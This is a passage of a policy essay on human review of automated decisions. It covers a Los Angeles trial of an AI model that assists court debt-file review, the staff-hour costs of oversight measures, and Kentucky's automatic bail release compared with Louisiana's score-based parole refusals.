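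This design makes checking faster. A reviewer checking the assistant's claim that a borrower last paid on 4 December 2022 can look at one line instead of searching 55 pages. The design helps less with a claim that evidence is missing, because there is no passage to open and the reviewer may still have to search the file.

The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's research attorneys, and then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 files and had up to ten minutes for each. Both groups had the same checklist and documents. The table gives the main results, some of them calculated from the paper's figures.

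| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the average requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Time spent on the average requirement | About 49 seconds | About 37 seconds |
| Rejected files that had a barring defect (11 reviews) | 73% | 82% |
| Accepted files that had no barring defect (193 reviews) | 82% | 91% |
| Noticed amounts that should have reduced the award (18 reviews) | 61% | 94% |

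Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points (a relative gain of 6.0%), and the students needed 25.9% less time. Both differences were statistically significant. The assistant helped most when students had to search several pages for a fact. They made 62% fewer mistakes about how much was owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was too old.

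The most important result for the debtor is how many barred claims the students rejected, which rose from eight to nine out of eleven. One extra rejection could easily be chance. The comparison also used only 204 reviews per group, about half of what 66 students with 12 files each would have produced, and the paper does not explain why.

Students caught most of the assistant's errors, but in a few cases they over-relied on it, accepting wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly. The benefit from its correct recommendations was larger than this loss. When Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names with ones that suggested a different race or gender, the assistant's accuracy hardly changed.

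The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements. The students who used it were right slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. In checking whether the amounts requested matched the original complaint, the assistant alone scored 93% and the students who used it scored 91%. The students corrected many of the assistant's mistakes but also introduced some of their own.

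It is unclear how well these results would carry over to the court. The students were new to the work, whereas court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. That experience could help staff notice a wrong answer, or it could make them more willing to skip the evidence once the assistant had been right for a month. The students used the assistant for only one session. A planned year-long study with the court should be able to detect such changes.

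The time limit matters even more. Court attorneys have about four minutes per file, while the students had up to ten. At the average speeds in the table, seven requirements took a student almost six minutes without the assistant and a little over four with it. This suggests an attorney could use the assistant properly in roughly the time now available, but nobody has tested it with a four-minute limit. Worledge and colleagues thought a shorter limit might increase the gain in accuracy, because unassisted reviewers would not get through the file. A shorter limit might also lead attorneys to stop opening the links.

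When a student ran out of time, the website marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied. Most requirements were in fact satisfied, so this often produced a correct answer that nobody had worked out, but it also let through any defect the student had not reached. The paper doesn't report how many answers the website filled in this way. A real court should leave unfinished files undecided.

### What other safeguards cost

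The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) surveys other ways to make review more than a formality. It draws on a few experiments but rarely gives effect sizes, and it doesn't estimate what the measures would cost. The estimates below are for 1,000 debt files like those in Los Angeles, which now take about 67 hours to review at four minutes each. They assume that a careful check takes 14.1 minutes, the time law students needed in the audit. The other assumptions are invented.

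| Measure | Assumption | Extra staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lower caseload or minimum review time | 14.1 minutes per file instead of 4 | 168 |
| Deciding before seeing the output | A careful check, then 1 minute to compare | 185 |
| Reasons for agreeing as well as overriding | 1 minute per file | 17 |
| Planted errors | 20 extra files | 5, plus preparation |
| Sampling audit | 3 people each check 50 files | 35 |
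| Second reviewer for every file | 14.1 minutes per file | 235 |
| Second reviewer for one file in ten | 14.1 minutes per file | 24 |

No court seems to have tested a caseload cap for people who review software output. The best evidence for a cap is indirect and comes from Huang's study of overloaded appeals courts and the experiments with timers. A cap is probably better than a minimum time per file, since a reviewer can meet the minimum by leaving the file open.

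More time won't help if managers don't want staff to disagree with the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically calculated debts from welfare and tax records, staff processed many notices without proper review because they had volume targets. A court that caps caseloads would also have to drop such targets.

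Asking reviewers to decide before they see the tool's answer has better experimental support. In the alien medicine experiment, timers increased reliance on bad advice much less among people who had to answer first. But this gives up most of the time the tool could save, and the EDPS suggests it for work that isn't urgent. A court could require it for a random tenth of files, which would take about 18 hours per thousand. The court would also learn how often reviewers change their answers after seeing the tool's.

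There is less evidence for requiring reasons. When officials have to explain only their overrides, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool, agreeing is less work. Requiring reasons for agreeing as well removes most of that difference, but a reviewer can paste the same sentence into every file or ask software to write it. Making the reviewer name the page that proves each requirement is met would be more useful, because an auditor could check it. Students in both groups of the Los Angeles trial had to answer each requirement separately, and the researchers suspected that this checklist had made even the unassisted students more accurate.

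Planting errors takes few resources and directly measures whether reviewers are paying attention. The EDPS recommends the airport system partly because screeners learn immediately what they missed. Becker and colleagues' letter-search experiment also suggests that planted targets can help people find real ones. But 20 errors per thousand files are too few to judge one reviewer. If someone catches 12 of the 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a court would have to combine results over several months.

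Sampling audits have a similar problem. If 4% of files contain a barring defect, a sample of 50 will include two on average. The EDPS also warns that auditors usually find mistakes after the decision has taken effect, and that people whose files are not in the sample get no protection. It suggests sampling more heavily where the stakes are high or the software's output is uncertain. An audit is still worth its 35 hours, because without one a court can't know how often its final decisions are wrong.

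A second reviewer can notice what the first one missed. In the Los Angeles audit, the students agreed on the last payment date only 88% of the time, so another reading would often raise a question. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work one after the other from those who work separately, without seeing each other's answers. Separate reviews protect better against deference and need not take longer, although someone has to resolve the disagreements.

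Even two independent reviewers may share the same incentives. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described by the EDPS, some of the 1,400 professionals received recruitment or lending recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. If two court employees both know that the court wants to clear its backlog, a second signature may add very little. For this reason, the EDPS discusses a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to rotate the people who oversee these systems and publish tests of how well they do it.

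Training takes little time by comparison, though trained reviewers would still need time to open each file. The 80-minute session in Los Angeles would take about 13 hours of staff time for ten reviewers. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias. Green cites other research in which training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

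The less demanding measures mostly help a court discover that its reviewers aren't checking. Fixing that probably requires either a tool that makes checking faster or many more staff hours. If neither is available, an organisation could follow the EDPS's proposal that organisations should treat a system as automated when their reviewers rely heavily on it. It could also go further and openly let the software decide.

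### Letting the software decide openly

An official who signs without reading takes time, catches no errors, and makes it harder to see who decided. If each signature takes one minute, an office that dropped 10,000 of them would free about 167 hours, enough for 333 half-hour reviews of disputed cases.

The software may also be more accurate than the official. Kleinberg and others simulated bail decisions by an algorithm and found that it could improve on judges' choices. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the judges they studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's doubts about giving people a general right to a human decision. A defendant might reasonably prefer an accurate rule, published in advance, to a tired judge who has three minutes for the case. Green accepts that trustworthy software should make most decisions that need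 little discretion, and that too much human involvement can make them worse.

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in a bail programme called Administrative Release to leave more time for riskier cases. It automatically released people arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual minor offences if they had low risk scores. They paid nothing, and no judge considered their release.

Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, compared eligible and ineligible people in the same counties before and after the change. The programme cut the hours eligible people spent in jail before trial by 43%. The share who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. For each additional person who missed court, eligible people together spent 26 fewer days in jail.

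The effects on missed court dates and new arrests were larger among people who would otherwise have had to pay money bail. Of those who would have come to court, 12% now missed it. An estimated 4.6% of those who would have avoided a new arrest were arrested again, although the strength of that evidence depends on the method. Albright calculated that ending money bail spared ten people a longer stay in jail for each additional person arrested.

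These results are evidence for a lenient rule more than for accurate software. Kentucky could in principle have ordered judges to release the same people, but its 2011 law had only recommended release, and judges still required money bail in many of those cases. Automatic release also saved time because nobody had to wait for a judge. Since the rule was public, officials could debate and change it. According to the advocacy group KyPolicy, a Kentucky order extended release without money bail to some people accused of the lowest-level felonies, and later amendments removed several categories it had covered.

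Louisiana has openly automated some parole refusals. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners rated low-risk by a tool called TIGER can ask the parole board for early release. ProPublica, which investigated the law with Verite News, reported that about 13,000 prisoners had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. TIGER gave a moderate rating to Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He had completed anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment, but officials cancelled his hearing two months beforehand because of the rating.

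The score depends mostly on facts that a prisoner can't change, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations. Its developers meant it to help prisons decide who needed classes or counselling. Before the new law, the board could disregard the score. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record, told the board he thought the score was wrong. The members voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. One success doesn't show that the board was usually right, but the new law prevents it from hearing cases like his.

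The law's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, said it would make the system more efficient, because unrealistic applications were delaying more deserving ones. But the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. In the law's first four and a half months, at least 70 hearings were cancelled because of the score.

The board released 185 people during Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to a later analysis by ProPublica. The score is only partly responsible for the drop. The law also requires unanimous votes and a longer clean disciplinary record, Landry has appointed five of the seven board members, and the effect of an earlier expansion of eligibility had worn off. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reported in May that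 the state had still largely given the board's power to the algorithm.

Kentucky automated a decision that helped the person arrested and kept a judge for everyone else. Louisiana automated the refusal and removed the hearing at which a prisoner could dispute it. Kentucky's approach is much easier to defend, but it doesn't fit cases such as debt claims, where a decision that helps one side hurts the other. A court could still let software return a defective claim to the debt buyer, who can correct and refile it, but require a person to approve any judgment against an absent debtor.

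A right of appeal would not be enough to correct the software's mistakes. If 500 of 10,000 automated decisions are wrong and one in ten of the people affected appeals, 450 errors will remain. Some of the 333 reviews that the office now has time for should therefore go to randomly chosen cases where nobody has complained.

### Withdrawing the tool and paying for staff

Green argued that if an agency trusts a tool only when people frequently override it, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. This seems right for parole, where the board has to judge whether someone has changed and the score includes almost nothing about their time in prison. Green's objection to police facial recognition would hold even if officers corrected every false match, because the police would still have a powerful means of surveillance and careful review would make it harder to argue for a ban.

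Staff can also gather information that someone reviewing the software's output would not see. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid low-risk based on incomplete answers. Another officer might have interviewed the neighbours, while a second person checking the score would have seen the same answers.

More staff might cost less than courts expect. Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. Raising the time spent on each from 4 minutes to 14.1 would take about 5,050 extra hours a year, or roughly three lawyers working 1,700 hours each. At an assumed $200,000 per lawyer, that is $20 per request. Debt buyers could reasonably pay this through a higher filing fee, as long as the court did not let them add the fee to the debt.

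But people with more time still make mistakes. In the trial, students without the assistant missed three of the eleven barring defects and wrongly rejected other files at twice the rate of students with it. In a court like this one, the new lawyers would probably do better with the assistant, provided they kept enough time to check its evidence.

Worledge and colleagues agreed that more reviewers would help, but pointed out that the number of claims is rising. At 14.1 minutes per file, another 10,000 requests a year would require between one and two more lawyers. The court's budget would have to grow with its caseload, and the court would have to hire the lawyers before withdrawing any tool its staff had come to depend on.
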